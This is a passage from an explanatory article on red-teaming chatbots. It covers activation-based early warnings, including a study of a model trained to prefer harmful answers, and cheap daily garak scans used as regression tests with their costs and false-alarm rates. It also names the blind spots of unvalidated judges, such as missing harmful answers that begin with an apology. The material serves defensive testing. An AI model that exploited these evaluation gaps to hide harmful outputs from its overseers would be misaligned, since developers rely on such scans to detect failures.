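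The method needs access to the model's activations, which customers of hosted models don't have. It also doesn't account for any filters and tools around the model, and it produces a ranking instead of an attack success rate. It is more promising as an early warning during training. The researchers trained a model to prefer harmful answers, and in about 76% of runs the internal measure changed before the model's behaviour did. A developer could run a proper scan when the measure changes.

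### Cheap scans as regression tests

A small red-teaming scan can serve as a regression test for a chatbot, checking after each change that nothing that used to work has broken. With 200 fixed prompts and one try each, a judged scan on Sol costs $1.70, or about $620 a year if it runs daily. garak includes a "fast" configuration for this kind of use, with a selection of light probes and no additional detectors.

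A scan can be useful even if nobody has measured its judge's error rates or checked how strong its attacks are. If the number of successful attacks rises from 4 to 20 after someone edits the system prompt, the developer has good reason to read the new ones.

Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the expected number of successes is four, chance alone will produce eight or more about 5% of the time. A daily scan that flags eight or more would raise a false alarm roughly every three weeks, so the developer should repeat the scan before looking for a cause.

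The main limit of an unvalidated scan is that it can detect only failures that its attacks trigger and its judge recognizes. If the judge misses every harmful answer that begins with an apology, the scan will report zero such answers both before and after an update that makes them ten times as common. A fall in successes is also ambiguous, because the attacks may have stopped reaching the model. Adding a few known successes and a small positive control to each run would catch some of these faults for a few cents a day.
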